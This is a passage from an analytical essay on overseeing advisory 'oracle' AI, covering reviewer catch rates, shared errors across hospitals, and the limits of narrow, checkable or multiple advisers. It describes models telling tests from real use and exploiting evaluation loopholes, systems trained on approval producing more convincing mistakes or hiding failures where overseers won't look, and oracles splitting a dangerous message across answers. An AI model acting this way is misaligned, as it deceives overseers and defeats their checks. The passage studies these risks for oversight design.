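That would also undermine the best available measurement. To plant an error, a tester must invent a convincing wrong recommendation, so the catch rate covers only mistakes that people can think of. It probably overstates how many of a more capable system's own mistakes reviewers would catch. Tests of the AI itself have a related weakness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.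 Mammography software cannot do either, so its results on old X-rays are easier to trust.

Shared errors are another difference in degree. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each see one patient with a rare condition, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of wrong advice. If every hospital had its own system with an independent 1 per cent chance of error, about ten patients would get wrong advice and about two would be harmed. If one model serves all the hospitals and has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about that condition, the average is still two, but about 200 patients are harmed if the model is wrong and none if it is right. Aviation has had faulty software across a whole fleet, as on the 737 MAX, but a general-purpose model could repeat one mistake across medicine, finance and defence at the same time.

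### Advice that has learned to win approval

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and this can change which errors reach the reviewer. A collision-avoidance system, by contrast, doesn't learn from whether pilots liked its last instruction.

Suppose a system makes 100 kinds of mistake equally often, and reviewers catch 80 of them. Its developer then trains it on the reviewers' decisions. If training replaces the 80 with correct answers, only the 20 kinds that reviewers miss remain. The catch rate falls from 80 per cent to zero, although the reviewers are just as skilled and no more harm gets through. If training replaces some of the 80 with more convincing mistakes, more harm gets through. Neither result requires the system to plan to deceive anyone.

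Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that AI agents push people out of the loop, describe how this could become a cycle. Tired overseers approve plans that sound fluent. Developers treat the approvals as signs of success and train the system to produce more confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next overseer even less likely to look closely. A system that can predict which parts of its work an overseer won't inspect could also confine its failures to those parts.

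This position paper reports no new experiment. It draws on research into older automation, early studies of language-model users, and developers' own accounts of finding it hard to stay attentive. This is good evidence that approving a long stream of actions is a poor way to supervise. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that the act of overseeing AI degrades the overseer, because much of the evidence about lost skill comes from people who used AI to do their work, not from people whose job was to check it. Airport screeners, for example, can still find most of the planted weapons when they get regular tests and feedback, even though they check images all day.

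The training cycle is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't measure it. Researchers could test it by following the same overseers for months, planting errors throughout, and comparing models trained on approvals from tired overseers with models trained on careful approvals.

Some of the paper's argument doesn't apply to an oracle. Mitchell and colleagues stress how hard it is to follow an agent's plan while it runs through many steps, but a person who receives one answer can stop and think about it. Limiting an AI to answers therefore removes part of the overseer's burden. The incentive to please remains, since developers can train an oracle on its users' approval as easily as they can train an agent that way. Mitchell and colleagues would use approvals in training only after auditing them against independent measures of how well people oversee.

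### Narrow questions, checkable answers and several advisers

One response to these problems is to limit an oracle to a single subject, and *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) argues for doing this with mathematics in particular. A narrow system's answers offer fewer ways to manipulate people, and testers can check more of its possible behavior. But many of the benefits people hope for from advanced AI, such as advice on policy or strategy, require answering broader questions.

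Answers to narrow questions can also be combined. If an oracle's answers come from a list of 32, two answers together can convey 1,024 different messages, and two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the system's reward to depend only on its next answer, and operators to verify and score each partial answer before asking for another.

Checkable answers offer better protection, because the reviewer doesn't need to match the adviser's ability. A simple program can verify a formal proof that no mathematician could have found, and a chemist can test a proposed catalyst. But the check has to come before any serious harm and cover everything that matters. Code can pass every test and still contain a security hole, and no experiment can safely show whether a rival would back down after a nuclear threat.

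Where nobody can check the answer, operators could compare several systems. A second system helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If half of each system's errors come from a shared fault, adding the second only about halves the risk that an error goes unnoticed. Systems trained on much the same text are likely to share some faults. Having the systems argue against each other helps only if at least one of them has found the flaw and a person can follow the argument. The safety argument for the Scientist AI covers a single predictor and leaves combinations of predictors to later work.

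Doctors dismiss alerts and judges overrule risk scores, so an advanced adviser might have less influence than the persuasion experiments suggest. But people would have few reasons to doubt an adviser that is nearly always right, and rejecting its advice at random would mostly mean rejecting good advice. The hotline staff who resisted wrong risk scores are a more useful precedent, because they had information of their own. People reviewing an advanced adviser's advice will likewise need evidence that the adviser neither supplies nor selects.
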